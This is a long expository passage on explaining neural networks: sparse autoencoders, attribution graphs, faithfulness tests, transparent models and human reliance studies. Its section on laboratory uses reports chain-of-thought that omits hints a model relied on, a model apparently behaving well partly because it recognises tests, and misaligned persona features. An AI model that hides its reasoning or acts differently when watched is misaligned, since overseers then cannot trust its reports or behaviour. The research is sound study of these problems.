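*Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) compared neurons with principal components in AlexNet, an early image classifier. In one layer, 42 components accounted for 80% of the variance in the activations, whereas it took 2,782 neurons to account for the same share. This comparison favours PCA, because PCA finds the directions that capture the most variance. The paper's better test measured how much accuracy fell when directions were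 removed, and in most layers removing the leading components reduced it more than removing the neurons with the highest variance. In a study with 22 people, images made to visualise the components were also easier to interpret, on average, than those for neurons.

*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest human test, with 481 participants. Each participant saw nine images that strongly activated a neuron or a CRAFT direction, and nine that did not. They then chose which of two new images belonged with the first nine, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

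| Experiment | Neurons | CRAFT directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet-50, with the two sets matched for subject | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, with the two sets matched for subject | 77.1% | 81.5% |

The second experiment is more convincing than the first, in which people could sometimes succeed just by noticing that one set contained no monkeys. The matching did not remove this problem entirely. The directions were also at least as important to the networks' outputs as the neurons, and their advantage grew in later layers. But the differences are moderate, and recognising a common pattern in nine images is only part of understanding a model. The results also don't favour arbitrary directions, and Olah and colleagues found random directions interpretable less often than neurons.

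### Sparse autoencoders

Factorisation, PCA and UMAP all replace many numbers with a few. A sparse autoencoder instead expands an activation vector into many more numbers, but allows only a few of them to be non-zero for any one input. Researchers call these numbers features, although each corresponds to a direction inside the network rather than to an input variable.

An encoder computes the strength of each autoencoder feature, fⱼ = ReLU(eⱼ · x + cⱼ), from the activation vector x. A decoder rebuilds the vector as x̂ = b + Σ fⱼdⱼ, where each dⱼ is a direction of length 1. Training adjusts e, c, d and b to minimise the average of

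|x − x̂|² + λ Σ fⱼ

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector, and the second penalises using many features or large strengths. Another design drops the second term and keeps only the k strongest features.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents three concepts by the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the first concept is present, with strength 2, the activation vector is (2, 0). Strengths of 2, 0 and 0 reproduce this vector, but so do strengths of 3, 1 and 1. The autoencoder's penalty on total strength favours the first set, which adds up to 2 instead of 5.

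Even with the right directions, the autoencoder can lose information. If all three concepts are present with equal strength, they cancel to (0, 0), and it finds none of them. The penalty also lowers the strengths. With λ = 0.2, the best value for the first concept is 1.9 instead of 2, because the reduction in the penalty outweighs the small error.

Autoencoders can make substantial errors when reconstructing a large model's activations. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. Fewer than 300 features were active per token on average, but the autoencoders left up to 35% of the variance in the activations unexplained. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) replaced one layer's activations in GPT-4 with an autoencoder's output.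 The model then predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computation.

To label a feature, researchers collect the passages that activate it most strongly, and a person or another language model describes what the passages have in common. The label may not fit passages that activate the feature more weakly. It also describes only when the feature is active, so researchers have to change the feature and observe the output to find out what it does. When Templeton and colleagues fixed a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its usual maximum, the model's replies described it as the bridge.

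### Shapley values for autoencoder features

Intervening on every feature takes a lot of computation, so it would help if attribution scores could identify the ones that matter. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, used sentences from film reviews to test whether they can, on GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, with an autoencoder of 32,768 features.

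They trained a linear classifier and a small neural network to predict from the features whether a review was positive, and calculated Shapley values for the outputs of both. They then raised each of 116 features in GPT-2 itself and measured how much more strongly the model favoured "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. The table gives rank correlations between the scores and the measured effects.

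| Score | Importance (size of effect) | Direction (towards positive or negative) |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, linear classifier | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Shapley values, neural classifier | 0.279 | −0.157 |
| Weights of the linear classifier | 0.096 | 0.410 |

The two correlations for importance are moderate but statistically significant, while those for the direction of Shapley values are not significant. In samples of only 20 features, no correlation remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Shapley values, integrated gradients and gradient times input agreed with each other much better (0.42 to 0.80) than with the measured effects, so agreement between methods is poor evidence of faithfulness.

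The failure on direction may be due more to averaging than to Shapley values. For a linear classifier, a feature's average signed Shapley value is its weight times the difference between its mean in the test sentences and its mean in the baseline sentences. This difference is largely due to chance because both sets came from the same collection of reviews. If a feature has a weight of 2 and a mean of 0.50 in the test sentences and 0.52 in the baseline sentences, its score is −0.04, even though it pushes the output up. Scores for individual sentences did better on direction, which fits this interpretation.

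Another limitation is that the Shapley values explain the classifiers, whereas the interventions measure GPT-2, which may use the same features differently. Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences by adding a positive or negative clause or removing a positive or negative word. Shapley values were much better than chance at identifying the features that changed after additions, but not after removals.

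### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph traces how active features influence one another as the model produces one output. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds the graph from transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to imitate part of the network's computation instead of rebuilding one vector. Making the graph readable takes five stages, each with a drawback.

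| Stage | What the analyst does | What the graph loses |
|---|---|---|
| Replace | Uses transcoder features in place of neurons | Whatever the features fail to reproduce, which becomes unlabelled "error" nodes |
| Freeze | Fixes the attention weights, which control how information moves between words, at their values for this prompt | The reason the model moved information from one word to another |
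| Link | Draws an edge for each direct effect of one active feature on another | Inactive features, even if their absence decided the answer |
| Prune | Keeps the most influential nodes and edges | Small effects, which may add up |
| Group | Merges similar features by hand and names the group | Differences within the group |

To prune, the software rescales the absolute effects entering each node to add up to 1 and puts them in a matrix M. The total influence over paths of every length is

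M + M² + M³ + … = (I − M)⁻¹ − I

If feature X supplies 70% of the influence on the output, and feature P supplies 90% of the influence on X, then P has an influence of 0.63 on the output through X. The software keeps the most influential nodes until they account for 80% of the total influence, then prunes the edges more lightly. Ameisen and colleagues found that pruning typically cut the number of nodes tenfold while reducing the behaviour explained by about 20%.

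In a companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced the question about Dallas. One path led from "Dallas" through features for Texas to "Austin", and another led there more directly. When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which was far stronger evidence for the intermediate step than the graph alone. But the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published were successes.

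### The model's own explanation

A language model can also explain its answer in text, which is easy to read and requires no access to the model's internals. But a plausible explanation may not describe how the model reached the answer. Lindsey and colleagues found such a mismatch when Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The attribution graph showed one path estimating the sum and another computing its last digit. When asked how it had got 95, the model described carrying the 1, the method taught in schools.

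Reasoning written before an answer may be more faithful than an explanation written afterwards, because the model can use it to reach the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested the faithfulness of such reasoning in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. If adding the hint switched a model's answer to the hinted option, the hint was very probably a cause. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

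Omissions also occur without planted hints. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models whether X was greater than Y and, separately, whether Y was greater than X. Some models systematically answered "yes" to both, or "no" to both, and gave a plausible argument each time. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o-mini but only 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. The test detects only biases strong enough to produce contradictions, so a low rate doesn't mean the remaining explanations are faithful.

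The evaluator METR (2025) argued in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* that tests with simple hints understate how informative written reasoning is, because a model can use such hints without writing anything down. When the hints were too complicated to use that way, the written reasoning almost always revealed their use. Written reasoning is therefore more trustworthy for a long calculation than for a bias that can act in a single step, such as favouring applicants from certain postcodes.

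A model's self-reports can also contain information about its decision rule. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose between options such as loans or flats using randomly generated weights for each attribute. The training examples showed only the choices, but the models could still report the weights with some accuracy. Further training on accurate reports improved their accounts of other decisions. If nobody knows how a deployed model weighs each attribute, its reports would still need checking by changing one attribute at a time.

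### Uses in AI laboratories

Laboratories mostly use these methods to investigate and monitor their models rather than to explain answers to customers. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI studied why GPT-4o gave harmful answers on many subjects after training on bad advice in just one (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). They compared autoencoder features before and after that training and found one associated with morally dubious characters. Strengthening this feature in the original model produced harmful answers, and weakening it in the retrained model reduced them.

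Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025), a report published with the model, describes a similar comparison. Features related to fake or suspicious situations had grown stronger during training, which raised the concern that the model behaved well partly because it recognised tests. When researchers suppressed such features, the model was less likely to mention being tested, and in some cases it behaved worse.

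Google DeepMind had less success with sparse autoencoders. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. Classifiers that used autoencoder features did worse on unfamiliar data than a linear classifier trained directly on the activation vectors. That linear classifier is essentially the one used to compute a concept activation vector. The team then gave autoencoder research a lower priority.

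In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) developed classifiers that detect attempted cyberattacks from a model's activation vectors. Existing designs that worked on short prompts often failed on long ones, so they changed how the classifiers combined information across a prompt. Their findings informed the misuse detectors that Google runs on its publicly available Gemini model. Such a detector can flag a conversation without identifying what in it was dangerous, so a reviewer still has to read the text.

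## Testing whether an explanation matches the model

Xie and Al-Moubayed changed each feature, measured the effect, and found that their Shapley values were unreliable about its direction. Most faithfulness tests use the same idea. The analyst removes part of the input, reruns the model and checks whether the output changes as the explanation implies. Looking at the explanation is not enough, because a person who sees a strange heatmap can't tell whether the model or the explanation is at fault, as *Unifying VXAI* points out. Another test, scrambling the network's weights, shows only whether a heatmap depends on the model at all.

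### Tests that remove features

As in the formula for Shapley values, let v(S) be the model's output when only the features in S are present. N is the set of all features, and N∖R is all of them except those in R. If an explanation simply names a set R of important features, two tests apply:

comprehensiveness = v(N) − v(N∖R)

sufficiency = v(N) − v(R)

Comprehensiveness is how far the model's output falls without the features named in the explanation, so a high value is good. Sufficiency is how far it falls when only those features remain, so a low value is good.

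If an explanation ranks all d features, the analyst can repeat both tests for every length of list. With Sₖ for the top k features,

deletion = average of v(N∖Sₖ) over k = 0, 1, …, d

insertion = average of v(Sₖ) over k = 0, 1, …, d

A good ranking makes the output fall quickly as features are removed and rise quickly as they are restored, so the deletion score should be low and the insertion score high. For the refused applicant, with a clean record as the baseline, removing the missed payment first gives risks of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, an average of 0.33. Removing the debt first gives an average of 0.37, so the missed payment should rank first. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion score from the insertion score to get a single score.

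Infidelity tests the sizes of the attribution scores φ as well as their order. If a perturbation I changes the input from x to x − I,

infidelity = average of (Σ φᵢIᵢ − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²

The sum is the change the scores predict, and the square brackets contain the actual change. A lower value is better, but the analyst has to choose which perturbations to average over.

### Inputs the model has never seen

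Like a marginal baseline, removing features can create unrealistic inputs. If greying out part of a photograph lowers the output, that part may have mattered, or the model may simply behave erratically on pictures with holes. Remove-and-retrain (ROAR), introduced in 2019, tries to separate these two causes. The analyst removes the top t% of features from every training and test case, trains a new model on the altered data and calculates

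ROAR(t) = accuracy of the original model − accuracy of the retrained model

The new model was trained on altered cases, so a loss of accuracy should reflect lost information. According to *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026), many popular methods did no better than random rankings on this test, and the order of the methods varied between datasets.

That result is weaker evidence against explanations of deployed models than it seems, because ROAR tests a retrained model rather than the one being explained. Suppose a lender records debt in two identical columns and its model uses only the first. An explanation that identifies the first column as important is correct, but removing that column and retraining doesn't reduce accuracy, because the new model can use the second.

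A retrained model can also identify the class from the shape of the removed area. If the pixels selected by a heatmap leave a cat-shaped hole in every picture of a cat, the model can learn to recognise the hole. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) describes a later test, ROAD, which addresses this by filling the gaps with estimated values instead of retraining the model. The result then depends on how good those estimates are, so *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* used two kinds of replacement.

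### A case where the tests conflict

With only two features, sufficiency and comprehensiveness always agree on which one to name, because removing one is the same as keeping the other. With three they can conflict. Take a different lender, whose approval score is

max(A, B) × (1 + C) / 2

Suppose A and B are two proofs of identity, either of which is enough, and C is a good repayment record, which doubles the score. Each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent. An applicant with all three has a score of 1.

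| Explanation | Score with only this feature | Sufficiency (low is good) | Score without this feature | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A} | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| {C} | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

{A}, the first proof of identity, does better on sufficiency, and {C}, the repayment record, does better on comprehensiveness. The first proof of identity is enough for half the score, but removing it doesn't lower the applicant's score because the second proof replaces it. Removing the repayment record does lower the score because nothing replaces it, but the record adds nothing without a proof of identity.

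Other tests don't settle the matter. The ranking A, C, B has the best insertion result of any order (0.625, against 0.5 for A, B, C or C, A, B) and the worst deletion result, also 0.625. The difference between the insertion and deletion results is zero for every order. Shapley values don't rank the features either, since each feature gets exactly one third.

Infidelity depends on which perturbations the analyst chooses. If the analyst removes one feature at a time, the scores (0, 0, 0.5) predict every change in the output exactly, so their infidelity is 0, while that of the Shapley values is 0.083. If the analyst removes two at a time, the infidelity of (0, 0, 0.5) rises to 0.33 and that of the Shapley values falls to 0.056.

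Conflicts like these also occur with real data. In *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026), a method that intervenes on image regions did best on the deletion test, while a gradient method did best on the insertion test, which tended to give broader maps higher scores.

A method can also score well because it works in a similar way to the test. In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) compared LIME, KernelSHAP and feature ablation, which sets one feature at a time to its average and records the change in output. They used 32 datasets and three types of model, and grouped the results by model performance. On a metric that also perturbs features and compares the changes with the explanation's scores, feature ablation averaged between 0.79 and 0.99 in every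 group, while KernelSHAP never averaged more than 0.57. Pereira and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between feature ablation and the metric. On a second, deletion-based metric, the three methods' averages never differed by more than about 0.04.

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) raises the same issue for language models. It argues that if deletion and insertion measure changes in probability, no method should in theory do better on them than scoring each word by the effect of zeroing it. It therefore measures how often the prediction flips. In the identity example, however, scoring features by removing them one at a time puts C first and misses the best insertion result, so the theoretical limit doesn't hold when features interact.

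### Choosing a test

Shanklin and colleagues explain these conflicts by separating each test into three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a favourable response from the model, and how to combine the results. They rewrote eight published criteria in this form and found three groups. The first group tests whether the scores predict changes in the output, the second whether the output depends on the named features, and the third whether those features are enough to support the output.

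Shanklin and colleagues attribute the disagreement among these eight criteria to ambiguity in the explanations. All eight compare an explanation's claim with the model's outputs, but a list of features doesn't make a definite claim. "{A}" could mean that the score depends on A, which is false in the identity example, or that A alone secures half the score, which is true. They therefore reject the account that people have rival ideas of faithfulness, and also the account that each criterion is an imperfect measurement of the same quantity, since better measurement would not remove the ambiguity.

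They propose choosing a reading on three grounds: the form of the explanation and what it explains, the rules on what it must disclose, and the purpose of disclosing it. They assessed the Wells Fargo procedure for credit refusals on the same grounds. In the identity example, an applicant who asks which document to guard most carefully needs comprehensiveness, and one who asks which to bring first needs sufficiency.

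This account makes the choice of test open to argument, but a developer could still run tests for all eight criteria, pick the most flattering result and then write a justification. Fixing the claim and the test before seeing any results protects against this. The account also excludes ROAR, which changes the model as well as the input.

### Disagreement between methods

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) is an early study of how data scientists handle conflicting explanations. It reports interviews with 25 data scientists who regularly used methods such as LIME and SHAP. Almost all of them (22) almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 (84%) had often met disagreements. They usually considered explanations to disagree when the top features differed, were in a different order or had opposite signs. Almost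 all of them thought the scores themselves were not comparable between methods. Krishna and colleagues therefore measured agreement by overlap. If two methods share three of their top five features, their feature agreement is 0.6.

In a separate online study, 24 data scientists saw pairs of conflicting explanations. In 86% of the responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as trusting a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve the conflict. There are now far more ways to measure explanation quality. *Unifying VXAI*, published in January 2026, sorted metrics from 362 publications into 41 groups and found no consensus on which to use.

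*GRANITE* (2026) traces disagreements between explanation methods to how they treat interactions and correlated features, and divides the data into regions where these matter less. In the example credit model, one could split applicants by whether they have missed a payment. Risk is linear in debt within each group, so LIME, gradients and Shapley values with a low-debt baseline agree on the effect of high debt, which is 0.10 in one group and 0.40 in the other.

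A single method can also give different explanations of the same prediction. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) found substantial differences between repeated runs on the same model and input. The runs could look stable when compared by the sizes of their scores, even though the top-ranked features kept changing. Summarising the baseline data by a few cluster centres reduced the variation but sometimes moved the explanation far from the one based on the full data, so stable results are not necessarily accurate.

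Other disagreements reflect real differences between models. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) found that SHAP attributions could differ even between models that make the same predictions. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) used such differences as a test, comparing the explanations of equally good models with how strongly each model responded to changes in the features. About 14% of the applicable pairs broke the expected relation, for both LIME and SHAP.

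### When attributions are no better than guessing

Suppose a model predicts risk from debt alone, with debt measured from 0 to 1, and an applicant has a debt of 0.5. Here are two such models, each linear between the points shown.

| Debt | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk in model 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Risk in model 2 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

With no debt as the baseline, SHAP and integrated gradients give debt a score of 0.20 in both models, because debt is the only feature and the scores must add up to 0.30 − 0.10. Yet paying off a little debt would lower the applicant's risk in model 1 and raise it in model 2.

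Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem is general. Their main theorem covers attribution methods that are linear and satisfy the efficiency axiom, which they call completeness. SHAP and integrated gradients are both examples. A method is linear in this sense if, when a model adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

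Suppose someone uses the scores to decide which of two behaviours a model has near an input, such as whether risk rises or falls with debt. Let the specificity be the chance of recognising the first behaviour and the sensitivity the chance of recognising the second, each for the least favourable model with that behaviour. The theorem says that

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin flip already achieves 1. The theorem has two main conditions:

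- The feature can vary over an interval around the input, and the baseline includes some values outside the interval the question is about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside that interval with piecewise linear behaviour outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size qualify.

The theorem also assumes that the person knows nothing about the model except its class and the scores. It applies to methods that satisfy two reasonable requirements, but Sarpong and Commey mistakenly cite it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of such requirements.

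The theorem doesn't apply to linear models, whose behaviour can be correctly inferred from most attribution methods, or to the example credit model, which has only four possible inputs. It also doesn't show that the scores for any particular model are misleading. Gradients are not complete, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that they reliably show whether a model responds to sufficiently small changes. SHAP still correctly divides the difference from the baseline according to its axioms.

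People use SHAP to draw conclusions about local changes, so it is fair to test it on them even if it is only meant to provide this division. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' overall survival measure. Model 2 shows that this inference can be wrong, since debt gets a SHAP score of exactly zero for an applicant with a debt of 1, although small changes in debt would change the risk. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) constructs further cases in which the only relevant feature has a SHAP score of zero.

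Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, because a worst-case theorem might matter little in practice. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They then tested whether explanation methods could be used to predict if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat chance on images.

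Their remedy is to define the task and query the model directly. To find out whether changing a feature by up to δ ever changes the output by at least ε, one can try n random values in that range. If the output can't change faster than L per unit, the chance of detecting such a response is

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries give a 92% chance. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000 queries for a chance above 90%. Direct querying also requires a value for L, which is often unknown for a real network. It is therefore best for narrow questions, such as whether a particular watermark or debt affects a decision.

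Retraining a model can reverse the order in which an explanation ranks two correlated features. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows that if the two features play interchangeable roles in the data, then for any model that ranks one above the other, there is an equally accurate model that ranks them the other way. In the paper's simulations, the order flipped between models about half the time. A ranking of such features can still be right about one deployed model, but it is no reason to think that the higher-ranked feature matters more in the world.

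### The case for transparent models

All these difficulties arise because the explanation is separate from the model. In her 2019 article *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued for using models that people can understand without a separate explanation. She wrote that an explanation that matched a model perfectly would be the model, so nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case in ten, and a person affected by a decision can't tell whether theirs is one of those cases.

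Rudin also denied that transparent models are usually less accurate than opaque ones when the data consist of meaningful columns. In her best-known example, a short list of rules about age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary score used in American courts. She proposed that nobody should deploy an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally accurate transparent one exists.

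The usual reply is that complex models are often more accurate, which Krishna and colleagues give as a reason for the interest in post-hoc methods. This is more convincing for images and text than for loan applications. Constraining the prostate cancer model to follow clinical expectations, for example, did not reduce its accuracy. A second reply is that no transparent design exists for some tasks. Moshkovitz and colleagues, including Rudin, concede this for large language models in a 2026 position paper.

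Rudin's argument about perfect explanations applies most clearly to surrogates that imitate a whole model. A narrow claim, such as "without the missed payment, the risk would be 0.20", can be entirely true without reproducing the model. Transparency also does not determine which reason to give, as the interaction in the example credit model shows. Her case for transparent models still seems strong for a lender with tabular data, because a reviewer can check any claim about such a model.

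Some researchers now try to build partial transparency into language models. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, describe Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. Just before the output, it passes its internal representation through a layer of named concepts, so that the score for each possible next word is

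Σ contributions of concepts + residual

The concepts come from a library of over 33,000, which the team used to label the training text. The team also hid random words during training, so deletion tests on this model avoid the common objection that masked inputs differ from the training data.

The company reports that Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. In smaller experiments, the concept layer reduced performance slightly, and the reduction didn't grow with the amount of computation.

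This is much less than Rudin asked for. The sum is exact, but the network that decides which concepts are active is as opaque as any other, and nobody could think through 33,000 concepts. The residual can carry unnamed information. A concept can also encode more than its label; the paper's example is a "sports" concept that includes gender. The design makes some explanations easier to test, but it can't be added to a model that a lender has already bought.

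### A test plan

1. State the claim before running any test. "The missed payment matters most" could mean that removing it would lower this applicant's risk the most, or that it would raise a clean record's risk the most. If a few queries can check the claim directly, use them instead of a general faithfulness metric.
2. Choose the intervention that fits the claim. Remove the named features to test whether the output depends on them, keep only those features to test whether they are enough, or make small changes to test local effects. Use replacement values that could really occur, and repeat the test with a second kind of replacement. Don't rank methods by a test that repeats the calculation behind one of them.
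3. Compare the explanation with a random one of the same size. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* uses random deletions matched in number for this purpose. In images, the random patches should also match in size and shape, since scattered holes may disturb a network more than a single large one. If there are only two features, a random explanation names the right one half the time, so test many cases.
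4. Report how much the result varies between cases, random seeds and baselines, including how often the top feature changes. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) is a good model. Its attributions beat random order by 0.217 on deletion and 0.271 on insertion. Over five random draws of the baseline data, the advantage ranged from 0.216 to 0.263 on deletion and from 0.269 to 0.284 on insertion. The insertion advantage was larger on average but varied much more between the series of sales figures, so the evidence for it was statistically weaker.

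## Testing whether an explanation helps its reader

An explanation can pass a faithfulness test and still be useless to its reader. "Useful" can also mean several things, and a study that measures one of them may provide little evidence about the others.

| Outcome | Question about the example lender | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the model | Would it accept this applicant with low debt? | Share of the model's outputs the reader predicts |
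| Catching its errors | Is this risk of 0.70 wrong? | Share of wrong outputs the reader rejects, and of right ones they accept |
| Deciding better | Should the loan officer grant the loan? | Agreement with the correct answer |
| Deciding faster | The same | Time per case |
| Feeling confident | How sure is the officer? | The officer's own rating |
| Finding the display clear | Does the chart make sense? | The officer's own rating |

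People can find a chart clear and still misread it. A loan officer might have no complaints about the waterfall plot but wrongly conclude from its bars that high debt alone leads to a refusal.

### Confidence without accuracy

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared eight Shapley variants, measuring accuracy, time, confidence and clarity. The 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews using data on card fraud, two kinds of credit, income and risks in pregnancy. They saw the model's risk score and could look up the details of the case. Except in a no-explanation control, they also saw a bar chart of the four largest Shapley values and short sentences generated from them, such as "Age value of 70 is high". The layout was the same for all eight variants, which differ in what replaces an absent feature. Participants chose "risk" or "no risk", rated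 their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and rated the explanation as clear or confusing.

The table gives odds ratios for accuracy, confidence and clarity. A ratio above 1 means higher accuracy or confidence than with no explanation, or a clearer explanation than average. Times are multiples of the time taken without an explanation.

| What replaces an absent feature | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity | Median time |
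|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 | 1.16 |
| The feature's average | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 | 1.03 |
| Uniform draws from the feature's range | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 | 1.11 |
| Marginal draws | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 | 1.01 |
| Marginal draws, each feature separately | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 | 1.06 |
| Conditional draws | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 | 1.05 |
| Counterfactuals | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
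| Cases with outputs in a chosen range | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 | 1.04 |

No variant reliably improved accuracy, but three raised confidence, with odds ratios of about 1.5 to 1.6. If someone would feel strongly confident about half the cases without an explanation, an odds ratio of 1.58 raises that share to 61%. Uniform and marginal draws had almost no effect on confidence, so Oliveira e Silva and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they write that explanations "consistently" increased it. Explanations did not speed up the typical review, and those with a zero baseline slowed it by 16%.

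The accuracy result is less conclusive than it looks. For marginal draws made separately, the standard error implies a 95% interval for the odds ratio from about 0.8 to 1.7. Someone who is right 80% of the time without an explanation could therefore be right anywhere from 76% to 87% of the time with one. The analysis also doesn't estimate the effect of explanations separately for cases where the model was wrong, so the study shows a risk that people will rely on the model too much, but doesn't show that they did.

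Deletion and insertion scores, the usual faithfulness tests, had no positive association with clarity or confidence. The finding on sparsity needs more care. The study measures it as

Σ |φᵢ| / √(Σ φᵢ²)

which is 1 if a single feature has all the credit and 2 if four features share it equally, so a lower value means a sparser explanation. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues report a negative association between sparsity and confidence, and take it as evidence against the assumption that sparse explanations are easier to understand. On their reading, people felt less sure when a few features had most of the credit. But they do not state whether they reversed the ratio for this analysis, and if they didn't, the association runs the other way. The averages for the eight variants don't settle it. Conditional draws gave the least sparse explanations and the highest confidence, while uniform draws gave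 the next least sparse and the lowest confidence. Either way, every chart had four bars, so the result doesn't show whether charts should have fewer.

### Following the model when it is wrong

Over-reliance means following a model when it is wrong, and under-reliance means ignoring it when it is right. Measuring only overall accuracy can miss both. For example, if explanations make people follow a model's yes-or-no recommendations more often, whether or not the model is right, they will make fewer errors when it is right and more when it is wrong, so their overall accuracy may not change.

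| | Follow it when it is right | Follow it when it is wrong | Accuracy if the model is right 80% of the time | Accuracy if the model is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 85% | 50% | 78% | 71% |
| Explanation | 95% | 80% | 80% | 65% |

A test with the better model would favour the explanation, even though people catch only 20% of the model's errors with it, instead of 50%. If the data later drift and the model gets worse, the explanation does harm.

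In experiments, explanations have both helped and harmed people's decisions. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) describes a 2023 experiment on predicting people's income, in which feature scores tended to increase over-reliance on the model when it was wrong. According to *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026), only one kind of explanation in that experiment, showing similar examples, improved overall performance. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, found that wrong recommendations substantially reduced clinicians' performance and that explanations occasionally made clinicians more likely to accept those recommendations.

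Written explanations in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, without measurably reducing people's willingness to override wrong advice. An explanation can help even when the model is wrong. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension of radiology*, some people who had answered wrongly on their own switched to the right answer after seeing the explanation for a wrong prediction, perhaps because it made them reconsider.

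For numerical estimates, *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) calls reliance appropriate if a person relies on the model when it is more accurate than they are and not when it is less accurate. In the study, ten clinicians estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images, first alone, then with a model's predictions, and finally with explanations that compared parts of the image with earlier scans.

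| | Alone | With predictions | With predictions and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Appropriate reliance | – | 65.8% | 69.2% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |

Explanations significantly increased the clinicians' confidence, but their effects on error and appropriate reliance were not significant. With only ten participants, the study could easily have missed a real benefit. Some clinicians did worse with explanations, and nothing the researchers knew beforehand predicted which ones. The clinicians who later called the explanations helpful tended to be those who had improved. The model alone had an average error of 9.4 days, so most of the clinicians would have done better to copy its predictions.

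### How data scientists misread explanation plots

Explanations can't improve decisions much if readers misunderstand them. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues watched 11 data scientists examine a model that predicted whether people earned over $50,000. Five used SHAP plots and six used plots of a transparent model that adds up one curve per feature. The researchers had built six common problems into the task. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which made the predictions spike at that age.

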